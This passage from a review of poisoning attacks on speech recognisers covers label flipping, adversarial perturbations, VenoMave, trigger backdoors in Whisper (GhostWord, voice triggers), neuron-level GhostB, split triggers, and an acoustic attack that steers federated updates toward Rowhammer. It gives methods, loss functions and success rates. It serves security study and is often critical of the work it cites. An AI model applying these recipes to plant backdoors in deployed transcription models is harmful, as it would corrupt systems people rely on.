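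Flipping the last fifth of the labels probably did so much more harm than flipping the first four fifths because the wrong labels were chosen at random. If a client flips 80 percent of its labels and spreads them over 35 wrong ones, 20 percent of the recordings of "yes" keep the right label, while each wrong label gets about 2.3 percent. "Yes" is still by far the most common label for that sound, so the model can learn it. Even at 90 percent, the right label is about four times as common as any wrong one. At 100 percent the right label disappears, and every recording of "yes" teaches the model a wrong answer. An attacker who always replaced "yes" with the same wrong word would need to flip only a little more than half of the "yes" labels to make the wrong one more common.

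Mai reports that accuracy recovered quickly after an attack, but only if the server did not pick the malicious client again. With 90 percent of labels flipped, accuracy was fairly stable over the last ten rounds because the server happened not to pick the affected clients. The thesis doesn't give the number of clients per round. If it was four of the 40, a given client would have a 35 percent chance of missing ten rounds in a row. The recovery therefore depended a good deal on chance, and a longer training run would give the server more opportunities to pick the malicious client again.

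The experiment shows that one malicious client can badly damage a small federation in a single round, but not how much damage to expect, because it involved few attackers and the thesis reports no repeated runs. The server also picked the malicious client at different times in different runs, so differences between the 80, 90 and 100 percent results could reflect timing as well as attack strength.

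### False transcripts of whole sentences

A recogniser that transcribes sentences may be trained on transcripts with missing, extra or wrong words. In a student project, *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets*, Bataev (2025) measured how such errors affect the RNN-Transducer, a recogniser that predicts each piece of text from both the sound and the text so far. The training was centralised and used LibriSpeech transcripts with artificial errors. Corrupting 20 percent of the words added 2.9 to 3.5 percentage points to the word error rate. Deleting half the words raised the rate from 6.8 to 81.4 percent.

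A transcript with missing words trains the model to output nothing while somebody is speaking. If half the words are missing, outputting nothing matches the transcript as often as outputting the word. False text also disturbs the RNN-Transducer because, during training, the part of the network that processes the preceding text receives the transcript. Bataev cites research in which extra words harmed recognisers trained with CTC more than wrong words did, and in which plain CTC training failed altogether when the insertion rate reached 50 percent.

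These errors were spread across the whole training set, whereas a malicious client controls only its own part. If ten of 100 equal clients deleted half their words, only 5 percent of all words would be missing, well below the levels that did serious damage. But averaging updates isn't quite the same as pooling data, and the malicious clients' high loss could give them more influence than their share of the data. Measuring this would require a federated transcription experiment.

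General damage of this kind also seems fairly easy to repair. *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025) trained wav2vec 2.0, a speech network pretrained on unlabelled recordings, on TED talks with deliberately misspelled transcripts. Even when every word in every transcript was misspelled, further training on ten minutes of accurately transcribed speech reduced the word error rate to 24.49 percent. When no more than half the transcripts were fully corrupted, the same ten minutes and a language model cut the remaining gap to below 2 percent. A server that keeps training on a little clean speech, as Gao and colleagues' server did, could probably undo much of this damage.

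### Adding noise, stretching and shifting

A client can also keep the correct label and spoil the sound. Mai added white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, and pink noise, which has more at low ones. The attacker sets the noise level by the signal-to-noise ratio $n$, in decibels. If $R$ is the average level of the speech (its root mean square), the noise should have the level

$$R_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{10^{\,n/10}}}$$

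The thesis's code has 100 where it should have 10, so at a setting of 10 decibels the noise is 20 decibels below the speech, at a tenth of its level instead of about a third. This makes the attack weaker than its settings indicate and may be one reason it lowered the final accuracy by only about 5 percent. Developers also often add noise to training recordings to make a model more robust.

When a client with stretched (slowed-down) recordings took part, accuracy fell from about 80 to 70 percent, though it ended at 85. The code's default setting halves the speed and then keeps only the first second, which can cut off part of the keyword, although Mai describes stretching as leaving the keyword undistorted. For example, if "seven" is spoken between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds, the stretched word runs from 0.6 to 1.6 seconds, and only its first two fifths remain after the cut. The client then trains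 on a fragment labelled "seven", which is close to training on a false label.

Shifting moves the audio by about a tenth of a second and wraps the part that runs off one end around to the other. Accuracy dropped from about 70 to 65 percent in the third round and finished at 86. A shift usually leaves the word intact, so it's unclear why it would do much harm. Accuracy often fluctuates early in training, which may be enough to explain a five-point dip in a single run.

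The thesis's last attack raises the pitch and inserts a short high-pitched sound as a backdoor trigger. It lowered accuracy by at most about two points on the combined real and synthetic data. It is hard to tell from that figure whether the backdoor worked, and Mai does not give an attack success rate. The printed algorithm also alters the sound without assigning a new label, so it is unclear what output the trigger was supposed to produce.

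### Changes calculated to raise the loss

Noise and stretching ignore what the model has learned. A client that has received the model can instead calculate which changes to a recording would confuse it most. Ordinary training holds the recording fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss:

$$\tilde{X} = X + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_X\, \ell(X, y; \theta)\big)$$

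Here $X$ is the spectrogram, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\ell$ the loss. The gradient shows whether raising each value in the spectrogram would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves each value up or down by the full perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

Tiny changes add up because a spectrogram has many values. The three-second message described earlier has 298 columns of 80 numbers, or 23,840 values. If the gradients have an average size of 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the loss rises by roughly 0.05 × 23,840 × 0.001, or 1.2. This reduces the probability of the correct answer to about 30 percent of what it was.

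This estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$X_{i+1} = \Pi\Big(X_i + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_X\, \ell(X_i, y; \theta)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ keeps every value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. *REVERB-FL* (Peechara and Sahay, 2025) used this method with $I$ steps of size $\varepsilon/I$. When the method starts from the original recording, these steps can move a value by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, so the projection matters only with larger steps or a random starting point.

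Researchers developed both methods to fool trained models. Peechara and Sahay adapted them to federated sound classification by having malicious clients alter their spectrograms before training. (They call this model poisoning, though the clients corrupt data.) Suppose a client changes a recording of "yes" until the model classifies it as "no", but keeps the label "yes". The change adds patterns that the model associates with "no", and training then teaches it to associate them with "yes". Genuine recordings of "no" contain the same patterns, so the model may start to misclassify them. The effect resembles label flipping, even though every label is correct.

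Training on adversarial examples can also make a model more robust. Adversarial training, a standard defence, trains a model on altered inputs with correct labels so that it learns to resist them, and Feng and colleagues describe it as broadly successful. Peechara and Sahay's own defence has the server do this with a small trusted set. Whether altered recordings harm or help presumably depends on the size of the changes and how much clean speech is included in training. An attacker who only computes FGSM examples with a small perturbation budget could make the model more robust.

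The method also requires more access than flipping labels, because the client must compute gradients and, in this version, alter the spectrogram inside the training program. Neighbouring columns of a spectrogram come from overlapping stretches of sound, so changing each value separately usually gives a spectrogram that no real recording would produce. An attacker who can only supply recordings would have to calculate the changes on the audio waveform.

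### How VenoMave changes the transcript of one recording

*VenoMave* tries to make a recogniser transcribe one particular recording as words of the attacker's choice, without altering that recording. It attacked hybrid recognisers trained centrally from scratch. In a hybrid recogniser, a neural network assigns each short frame of sound to a state, which is roughly a piece of a word. A separate decoder then finds the most likely words for the sequence of states.

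To turn "eight" into "nine", the attacker first picks a sequence of states that the decoder will transcribe as "nine". Suppose "eight" takes up six frames, with the states 8₁, 8₂, 8₃, 8₄, 8₄, 8₅. The attacker checks how long each state of "nine" usually lasts in the training data and might choose 9₁, 9₂, 9₂, 9₂, 9₃, 9₃. This divides the task into six smaller ones, such as making the network classify the first frame as 9₁. Choosing the sequence at random instead lowered the success rate from 83.3 to 60 percent.

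For each of these tasks, the attacker selects training frames already labeled with the desired state. The number of frames depends on how often the original state occurs, because genuine frames counteract the poisoned ones. At a budget of 0.005, the attacker poisons 20 frames if the original state has 4,000 frames in the training data.

The attacker then alters the sound of the selected frames so that they surround the target frame in feature space. The features are the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, and the last layer picks a state by comparing weighted sums of them. If state 9₁ beats another state for every poisoned frame, it also beats that state for the average of those frames, because the average of several positive margins is positive. The same holds for any point between them. The attacker therefore minimises the distance between the target's features and the average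 of the poisoned frames' features:

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\Big\|\,\Phi_m(x) - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Phi_m(x_p)\Big\|^2}{\big\|\Phi_m(x)\big\|^2}$$

Here $x$ is the target frame, $x_1$ to $x_P$ are the poisoned frames, and $\Phi_m$ computes the features in the $m$-th of $M$ substitute models. For example, if the target's features were (2, 1), two poisoned frames with features (1, 0) and (3, 2) would bring the distance to zero, though neither matches the target. Training on the poisoned data changes the features, so the attacker retrains the substitute models from scratch and adjusts the frames again, for up to 20 rounds.

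The main tests used TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digit sequences with 8,623 training recordings. With eight substitute models, the attack succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, or 86.7 percent. It altered an average of 25 seconds of sound (0.17 percent of the training data), spread over about 388 recordings (4.5 percent of the total). With only 6 seconds of altered sound, the success rate was 23.3 percent. The word error rate on clean test recordings rose from about 1.2 to 2.2 percent, which a developer might not notice. Human listeners could still transcribe most of the poisoned recordings correctly.

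The attack still worked when the attacker knew less. It succeeded in 83.3 to 86.7 percent of trials when the recogniser had a different network design and training settings, and in 86.7 percent when the attacker also had no access to the clean recordings used to train it. The success rate was 80 percent when the recogniser trained on the attacker's half of the data as well as its own. The researchers suggest that the extra clean speech competed with the poison, but the difference is only two trials out of 30.

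Replacing several words at once was harder. The success rate was 75 percent for two digits and 60 percent for three or four. If each word were replaced independently with an 86.7 percent chance of success, the rates for two, three and four digits would be similar, at 75, 65 and 56 percent. By the same reasoning, replacing every word of a 20-word sentence would work about 6 percent of the time. An attacker who needs to change only one word of the sentence wouldn't face this problem.

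On the 35-word Speech Commands dataset, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, or 73.3 percent. (An earlier version of *VenoMave* reports 80 percent in the text, but its table also shows 11 successes.) The researchers then used the poisoned data from those 11 trials to train an end-to-end keyword recogniser, which has no separate decoder, and the error carried over in only four. The attack has therefore not been shown to work well on end-to-end networks, which most federated speech research uses, let alone on one that transcribes full sentences.

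### Would federated training make it easier?

*VenoMave* argues that its poisoning attack would work in federated learning, since nobody can check a client's data. It also cites its limited-knowledge tests as evidence that controlling part of the data is enough. However, the paper includes no federated experiment, and the recogniser in its tests trained on all the data in one pool.

If nobody checks the transcripts, an attacker who has the target recording can simply add it to the client's training data with the false transcript, without using substitute models or altering any frames. A client also receives the real model each round, so it can test whether the model has learned the error.

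Other features of federated training make the attack harder. On TIDIGITS, the attack altered 4.5 percent of the recordings. One of Gao and colleagues' ten institutions holds about twice that share of the data, but an average phone among their 4,095 holds about 0.02 percent. Updates from honest clients may also gradually correct the error in rounds when the server doesn't pick the malicious one. Starting from a pretrained model, as most federated speech systems now do, also seems to make the attack less effective. When *VenoMave* poisoned only the data for fine-tuning a clean model, the attack's success rate fell from 83.3 to 63.3 percent.

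Newer attacks on end-to-end transcription mostly plant triggers instead of targeting one recording, and they too use central training. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) poisoned the fine-tuning of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, by adding a sound to the end of recordings and a chosen phrase to the end of their transcripts. *GhostWord* (2026) changes only one word in each poisoned transcript. After further fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still succeeded on Whisper 86 to 90 percent of the time. The ten minutes of clean speech that largely repaired a model trained on misspelled transcripts might therefore do little against an attack that changes only one word per transcript.

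## How are hidden triggers planted in a federated speech model?

A backdoor leaves a model's behaviour unchanged until a particular condition, the trigger, occurs in the input. The trigger can be a sound, a change of pitch or the identity of the speaker. The attacker plants the backdoor by training a client's copy of the model on ordinary speech with correct labels and on triggered speech with false ones.

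### Training for two goals at once

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, state the attacker's goal as two conditions. If $F$ is the clean model, $\tilde F$ the backdoored one, $x$ an input, $\delta$ the trigger and $y_t$ the output the attacker wants, then

$$\tilde F(x) = F(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde F(x \oplus \delta) = y_t$$

where $x \oplus \delta$ is the input with the trigger added. The usual way to achieve this is to minimise a loss with two parts:

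$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(F_w(x),\, y)\big]}_{\text{normal behaviour}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}\big[\ell(F_w(x \oplus \delta),\, y_t)\big]}_{\text{hidden behaviour}}$$

The first part is the average loss on ordinary recordings with their correct labels $y$, and the second is the average loss on triggered recordings labelled $y_t$. With only the second part, the model could reach zero loss by outputting $y_t$ for every input. The first part rules this out, so the model must learn to tell triggered recordings from ordinary ones.

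Suppose a client has 100 recordings of "no". The attacker adds a beep to 20 of them and relabels those as "yes". If the network ignores the beep, its best option is to give "no" a probability of 0.8 and "yes" 0.2 every time, which leaves an average loss of 0.5. Using the beep can bring the loss close to zero, so training pushes the network to use it. If the attacker had flipped the same 20 labels without adding a sound, the network would only have become less sure of "no".

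In sentence transcription, $y$ and $y_t$ are whole transcripts, and $y_t$ can depend on what the speaker said. *GhostWord* overlays one spoken word with a noise of about 400 milliseconds and replaces only that word in the transcript, for instance "denied" with "allowed", so the model must still get every other word right. The attack can also train a model on several noises, each tied to a different word, so that an attacker could combine them to rewrite a sentence.

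Honest clients train the model only to transcribe speech correctly. The server averages their updates with the malicious one, which weakens the hidden trigger unless the attacker takes part repeatedly or scales up the malicious update, as in model replacement.

### Why average accuracy misses a backdoor

A server normally tests a model on ordinary speech, which doesn't contain the trigger, so the test doesn't check how the model responds to it. Even if one recording in a thousand contained the trigger, and the backdoor changed one word in ten in those recordings, the word error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

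Measuring the attack requires scoring recordings that contain the trigger separately. When *GhostWord* added its trigger to the test recordings, a centrally trained Whisper-Small had a word error rate of 26.0 percent, compared with 15.2 percent without the trigger, and the attack success rate was 90.8 percent.

The attack success rate should leave out recordings whose correct output is already the target. With ten equally common keywords, a perfect clean model would otherwise score 10 percent. Running the same test on a clean model also helps, because ordinary errors sometimes look like successful attacks. In *You Are the Trigger*, which uses a person's voice as the trigger, a clean model scored 3.4 percent on an attack that adds or removes "not". The rate also depends on what counts as success. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of speech language models, counts a transcription attack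 as successful only if the output matches the target phrase exactly.

Another necessary measurement is the false-positive rate, the share of untriggered recordings that produce the attacker's output anyway. *You Are the Trigger* reports all these figures for centrally fine-tuned models (in percent):

| Model and hidden behaviour | Attack success | False positives, other speakers | Word error rate, LibriSpeech | Word error rate, FLEURS |
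|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, fixed phrase | 90.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 → 4.2 | 6.7 → 13.2 |
| Parakeet, fixed phrase | 97.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 → 3.1 | 9.2 → 10.3 |
| Whisper-medium, "not" added or removed | 35.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 → 6.3 | 6.7 → 19.7 |

The arrows show the change from the clean model to the backdoored one. The attack used LibriSpeech in training but not FLEURS, another speech collection. The first model's error rate nearly doubled on FLEURS, but a developer who tested it only on LibriSpeech would see a small loss of accuracy. The false-positive rate also depends on the speaker. For one target, the actor Naomi Watts, it was 0.8 percent on the usual test speakers but 10.9 percent on the speakers whose voices most resembled hers.

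Researchers can measure attack success because they know the trigger. A server doesn't, so it has to look for indirect signs.

### Added sounds, ultrasound and pitch

The simplest trigger is a fixed sound. As a baseline, *GhostWord* put a 100-millisecond ringtone at the start of recordings and gave them all the same false transcript. This worked on 99.5 percent of triggered recordings with Whisper-Small. But a sound outside the speech is easy to remove, and cutting out the non-speech parts reduced the success rate to 2.5 percent. *GhostWord*'s own trigger is noise laid over a word, at least 22 decibels quieter than the speech, and it still worked 89.1 percent of the time after the same treatment. *Hidden in Plain Sound* instead uses environmental sounds, which could pass for ordinary background noise.

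An ultrasonic trigger is too high for people to hear, but a recording can contain it only if the sampling rate is high enough. Digital audio can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Human hearing reaches about 20,000 hertz, so an ultrasonic pulse needs more than 40,000 samples a second. Speech systems often use 16,000, which leaves nothing above 8,000 hertz. Writing the pulse directly into a training file with that lower rate doesn't avoid the limit.

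Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PBSM*, designed a trigger that avoids this limit by combining pitch boosting with sound masking, the effect in which a loud sound makes a nearby one harder to hear. It has four steps:

1. Convert the recording into frequencies and raise its pitch by five semitones. This multiplies each frequency by about 1.33, so a voice at 200 hertz moves to 267.
2. Find the loudest stretch of the recording, at least 200 milliseconds long.
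3. Insert a loud signal lasting only milliseconds just before or after that stretch, where it is harder to notice.
4. Convert the result back into sound and give it the target label.

A convolutional network looks for local patterns, so it picks up the short signal easily. The pitch change worked better on a network with an LSTM layer, which processes a recording in order and carries information forward, because the change affects the whole recording. With less than 1 percent of the data poisoned, short signals and ultrasonic pulses barely worked on this network.

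Cai and colleagues tested PBSM on centrally trained keyword-spotting models. They trained three networks on nine tenths of a set of 23,682 recordings of ten words from Speech Commands. With less than 1 percent of the training data poisoned, or fewer than about 210 recordings, the average attack success rate was close to 90 percent. Accuracy on ordinary recordings, originally about 95 percent, changed by an average of 0.64 percentage points. In a listening test, 19 of 20 volunteers found the altered recordings natural and intelligible, and nobody noticed the short signal. The test apparently included only altered recordings, so it doesn't show whether people could tell them from the originals.

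A malicious client could easily produce 210 poisoned recordings. It is unclear whether they would have the same effect after averaging, and Mai's federated test of a similar trigger did not measure attack success.

### A voice as the trigger

The triggers above require someone to alter the sound while the model is in use. *You Are the Trigger* removes this requirement by making the model respond to one person's natural speech. The attacker needs only a few recordings of that person. For the actor Judi Dench, two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program gave the 90.2 percent success rate on Whisper-medium. Without the cloned speech, the rate was 72.6 percent. Four other actors were harder to target, with average success rates between 49.9 and 67.7 percent.

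A speech recogniser normally learns to ignore who is speaking, so the attack first trains the model to identify 251 speakers for 4,000 steps while it continues to learn transcription. The model then trains for 6,000 steps on the target's speech with false transcripts and on other people's speech with normal ones. The first stage made little difference to the success rate for a fixed phrase, though it reduced the damage to ordinary transcription. It raised the success rate for adding or removing "not" from 12.6 to 35 percent, presumably because that task requires the model to combine the speaker's identity with the content of the sentence.

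### GhostB, a trigger inside the network

In *Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Xu and Zhang (2024) placed the trigger inside the network instead of in the recording. Their attack, GhostB, used federated training, but the task was to recognise who is speaking. Each neuron, a small computing unit in the network, produces a value for every recording. The attacker picks neurons close to the output, measures their values on the client's training data, and chooses a trigger value that occurs naturally at the desired rate, say in one recording in a thousand.

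The malicious client runs one round of backdoor training after every two rounds of normal training. In the backdoor round, it sets the chosen neurons to the trigger value for every recording and changes the label to the speaker the attacker wants, but leaves the audio unchanged. The network learns to predict that speaker whenever those neurons take that value.

The simulation had 3,000 clients. In each round, the server drew ten, one of which was always malicious, and combined their models with FedAvg. Xu and colleagues used TIMIT and LibriSpeech with one network, and VoxCeleb2 and LibriSpeech with another. They report a success rate of 100 percent once the backdoor activates, for speakers both in and outside the training data. Accuracy on ordinary recordings was between 97.9 and 99.8 percent.

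The backdoor activated on only 0.13 to 0.85 percent of recordings, however, and the attacker can't choose which. An outsider can't set a neuron's value in the finished model, and the attack doesn't provide a sound that would produce the right one. At a rate of 0.14 percent, as on TIMIT, an impostor would need about 700 attempts on average, even if every attempt had the same independent chance. A login system would probably lock the account long before that, and one person's recordings may never produce the value at all. The system would also occasionally mistake ordinary users for the target speaker, which is a security problem even though the attacker has little control over it. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing neurons whose values differ between male and female voices, which would make the trigger more predictable.

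Using more neurons planted the backdoor faster but should make it activate less often. By the paper's formula, which treats neurons as independent, two neurons that each reach their trigger value once in a thousand recordings would do so together once in a million. The experiments used up to 50 neurons, and the success rate of 100 percent does not measure how often all 50 would reach their trigger values by chance.

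The attack also requires a great deal of control. Xu and colleagues assume a dishonest company that provides the training service and can change the model and the whole training process, but not the data. A user who only supplies recordings could not force values inside the network. Another strong assumption is that every round is guaranteed to include an attacker. If one client out of 3,000 were malicious, the server would pick it about once in 300 rounds, so the attacker would need 300 malicious clients to average one per round. Three robust aggregation rules, including the median, made GhostB ineffective.

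### Splitting a trigger among clients

Several malicious clients can each train on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger on the finished model. If the trigger were a sound made of four tones, for example, each of four clients would add one tone to its recordings. Researchers introduced this distributed backdoor attack in 2020 on images, where the pieces were small bars in the corner of a picture. They reported that it was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than having one attacker train on the full trigger.

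In their critical review *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out that this comparison changes more than the trigger, because the split attack also has more attackers, who send more poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies they reviewed compared split and full triggers with the same number of attackers. They did so themselves in 875 federated training runs, all on images.

Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised the success rate in every configuration they measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, instead of having each use the full trigger, changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. When they approximated one of the original experiments, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates had a success rate within 6.1 points of that of four attackers with the full trigger.

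Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. On small photographs, 100 honest rounds after the attack, splitting had raised the success rate by 16.6 points when the bars were in the four corners but lowered it by 9.6 points when they were close together. A sound trigger's pieces could be far apart in time or in frequency, but nobody seems to have tested whether either has the same effect.

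A single piece of the trigger can also activate a model trained on separate pieces. In such models, the most effective piece achieved a median of 86 percent of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19 percent in models trained on the full trigger. A speech model with a four-tone trigger might therefore respond to one tone, which would make accidental activation more likely.

Server sampling is another obstacle. If four of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, all four take part in the same round about once in 18,700 rounds. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an image and text benchmark, sampled attackers at random and compared split and full triggers of the same size. With 10 percent of clients malicious, the split trigger's success rate was 37.8 percent on small photographs, compared with 58.2 percent for the full trigger, and 0.2 percent on handwritten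 characters, compared with 65.2 percent. When the attackers participated together, as in the original study, the split attack was stronger and lasted longer.

### How long does a backdoor last?

A backdoor can fade while honest clients keep training, as it did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, even though honest clients usually have no triggered recordings that would correct it directly. Dao and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack stops in which its success rate stays above 50 percent. With plain averaging, a fixed image trigger lasted 263 rounds on photographs and 48 on handwritten characters.

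The server's step size also affects how quickly the planted change fades. Suppose honest training removes 1 percent of the change per round at full step size. Half of it is gone after 69 rounds. At a tenth of the step size, this takes about 690 rounds. A smaller step also slows the planting. Dao and colleagues observed both effects and recommend a step size between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

An attacker can make a backdoor last longer by building it on features the model needs anyway. Zhu and colleagues train the model to represent triggered inputs much like genuine examples of the target class. They also search for a trigger that already pushes the model towards that class. Training by honest participants has to preserve the features of the class, so it may also preserve the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues report that their attack, designed for images, still worked after 1,000 rounds without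 the attacker, while conventional backdoors typically decayed after 100 to 200. In Dao and colleagues' tests on photographs, one attack with an optimised trigger reached a success rate of up to 60 percent before the attacker had poisoned the model. Part of that attack's apparent durability therefore comes from weaknesses of the clean model.

Many studies don't measure whether a backdoor persists after the attacker stops sending poisoned updates. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 studies they examined reported no results from a period with only honest clients. A high success rate during the attack doesn't show that the backdoor would survive afterward.

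For speech, the closest evidence comes from centralized fine-tuning on clean data, and it is mixed. This fine-tuning removed the backdoor in *You Are the Trigger*, but GhostWord mostly survived it. Federated training might especially weaken a voice trigger, because the targeted person may be an honest client whose phone would train on the voice that activates the backdoor, with correct transcripts. Honest clients with high voices might similarly weaken a pitch trigger, whereas an artificial noise would rarely appear in anybody's recordings.

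### Could a client plant one in a model that transcribes sentences?

No one seems to have published a test of a backdoor in a federated model that transcribes sentences. Besides GhostB, the closest federated work is a 2024 attack on speaker verification, cited in *STEP* (2026), a paper on detecting audio backdoors. A speaker verification model decides whether a voice belongs to a particular person, so its output is much simpler than a transcript.

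The centralised attacks on transcription show that such backdoors are possible, but they use far more training than a typical client does. The voice attack used 160,000 training examples, counting repeats (10,000 steps of 16 recordings each), while a phone in Xiao and colleagues' system trains on two examples per round. An attacker who can only corrupt that phone's recordings would have very little opportunity to teach the model a new rule.

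An attacker who controls the training software doesn't have this limit. They could download the shared model, train the backdoor elsewhere on public recordings for as long as necessary, and then try to insert the result by model replacement. A cap on update size would force them to spread the change over many rounds, while updates from honest clients keep weakening it. This would be difficult for an attacker who controls one phone among thousands, but one who controls one of ten institutions that take part in every round could keep renewing the backdoor until training ends.

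## Can sound played near clients' microphones steer the shared model?

An attacker who controls no client might still influence the shared model by playing sound through a loudspeaker. If a phone records the attacker's sound along with its owner's speech and later trains on the recording, the sound affects the update that the phone sends. Yuan, Hao and colleagues simulated such an attack in *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025, revised 2026). Their attack is one of the few on federated models that transcribe whole sentences.

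The attack is designed to corrupt the server's memory, not to teach the recogniser a wrong word. The added sound is meant to make the clients' updates change the same few weights repeatedly, so that the server keeps accessing the same small part of its memory. Enough accesses in a short time can corrupt neighbouring data, a hardware fault called Rowhammer. The simulation showed that added sound can concentrate the updates, but the claim that this would corrupt the server's memory rests on a calculation that leaves out most of the data in each update.

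### Making updates fall on the same weights

The attack relies on sparse updates, in which a client saves bandwidth by sending only its largest weight changes. Suppose a model has five weights, and training changes them by 0.01, −0.30, 0.02, 0.25 and −0.04. A client sending only the two largest changes would send −0.30 and 0.25, along with their positions, 2 and 4, so that the server can apply them to the right weights. Yuan and colleagues had clients send the largest 0.1 or 0.05 percent of their changes. In a model with 8.7 million weights, 0.1 percent is 8,700 changes.

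Different recordings usually produce different sets of largest changes. The attacker wants a sound that brings the same weights to the top every time. The repeated update rate measures how well this works:

$$\text{repeated update rate} = \frac{|U_1 \cap U_2| + |U_2 \cap U_3| + \dots + |U_{T-1} \cap U_T|}{|U_1| + |U_2| + \dots + |U_{T-1}|}$$

Here $U_t$ is the set of weights that the update at step $t$ changes, and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose three successive updates each change ten weights. If the first and second share seven of them, and the second and third share eight, the rate is 15/20, or 75 percent.

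The weights should also lie close together, since memory stores neighbouring weights side by side. To measure this, Yuan and colleagues find the shortest stretch of the model that contains 90 percent of the updated weights and divide its length by the model's length. If nine of ten updated weights lie between positions 5,000 and 5,099 in a model of 10,000 weights, the stretch is 100 positions long, or 1 percent of the model.

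### How repeated accesses can corrupt memory

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Before reading or writing a row, the memory controller has to open (activate) the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charges in the rows next to it. The memory normally refreshes all charges every 64 milliseconds, so the disturbance does no harm. But if something opens the same row hundreds of thousands of times between two refreshes, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to change its bit, so an attacker can corrupt bits without accessing them. *HammerScope* (Cohen, Tharayil and colleagues, 2022) traces the weakness to shrinking memory cells, which made memory denser but less reliable.

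Rowhammer attackers usually run a program on the target machine. Yuan and colleagues want the server to do the hammering itself while it handles updates. One obstacle is that a processor mostly reads frequently used data from its cache, a small, fast store, instead of from main memory. The researchers therefore assume a server with several common optimisations. It keeps the model at a fixed place in memory and uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), a technique common in data centres that lets network hardware write incoming data straight to memory without involving the processor.

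### How the agent learns which sounds to add

The attack uses reinforcement learning, like Li and colleagues' attack on updates, but here a program called the agent learns a policy for choosing sounds instead of updates.

The learning method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). After each trial, PPO compares the reward with the reward it expected. The difference is the advantage $\hat A$, which is positive if the sound did better than expected. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase

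$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r\hat A,\; \operatorname{clip}(r,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,\hat A\big)\Big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio $r$ compares how likely the new and old policies are to choose the same action $a$ in the same situation $s$. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$ with the nearest limit. Suppose a sound has an advantage of 2 and $c$ is 0.2. Making the sound 1.1 times as likely gives a score of 2.2. Making it 1.5 times as likely would give 3.0, but clipping limits the score to 2.4, so raising the ratio above 1.2 doesn't increase the score. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that the policy would change too much in one step without a limit. PPO usually estimates the advantage using a second learned function, according to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language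 Models* (2026).

In the first of two training stages, the agent observes the clean recording and a list with one entry for every weight in the shared model. An entry is 1 if a recent update changed that weight and 0 if it didn't. The agent therefore has access to what clients send to the server, which an attacker with only a loudspeaker would not have.

The agent's action is the sound to add, which may change each audio sample by at most 0.1. A three-second recording has 48,000 samples, far too many to set individually through trial and error, so the agent chooses a much shorter code. A fixed decoder turns this code into a series of equally long pieces of sound.

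The reward has three terms:

$$R_t = \alpha\,\text{EMD}(u_t, u_{t-1}) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{\|u_t[i{:}j]\|_0}{\|u_t\|_0} \;-\; \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}$$

The list $u_t$ marks the weights that the latest update changed, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term. EMD is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the marks in one list must move to match those in the other. If one update changes weights 100, 101 and 102 and the next changes 100, 101 and 105, one mark must move three places. If the next update instead changes weights 9,100, 9,101 and 9,102, each mark must move 9,000 places.

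The formula adds this distance to the reward, so if $\alpha$ is positive, the agent's reward increases with larger shifts in the updates. But according to the text, the term is supposed to penalise large shifts and keep the updates in one place. Either the formula should have a minus sign or $\alpha$ should be negative. The high overlap in the results suggests that the program did penalise the distance, but doesn't prove it, because the second term also rewards updates that stay in one place.

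The second term is the share of updated weights that lie in a target range, from position $i$ to position $j$. Yuan and colleagues base this range on the weights that already dominate the updates in early rounds, so the agent strengthens an existing tendency. The experiment doesn't show that sound could direct updates to weights the attacker chooses. The third term penalises additions that are easy to notice.

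### What happened in the simulation

The simulation used three small speech recognisers (Conformer-CTC-S, Squeezeformer-XS and QuartzNet 5x5) and a separate image classifier. The speech recordings came from the English part of Common Voice, which has 1.1 million clips and more than 3,000 hours of speech. The researchers split the recordings at random among 20 to 50 simulated clients. They stored each model weight in 4 or 8 bits to speed up training. Every client trained on recordings mixed with the agent's sound and with random noise, which simulated differences between rooms.

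The agent trained for 800 iterations of 100 federated rounds each, or 80,000 rounds. The repeated update rate reached 53.7 to 76.0 percent, depending on the model and how many changes each client sent.

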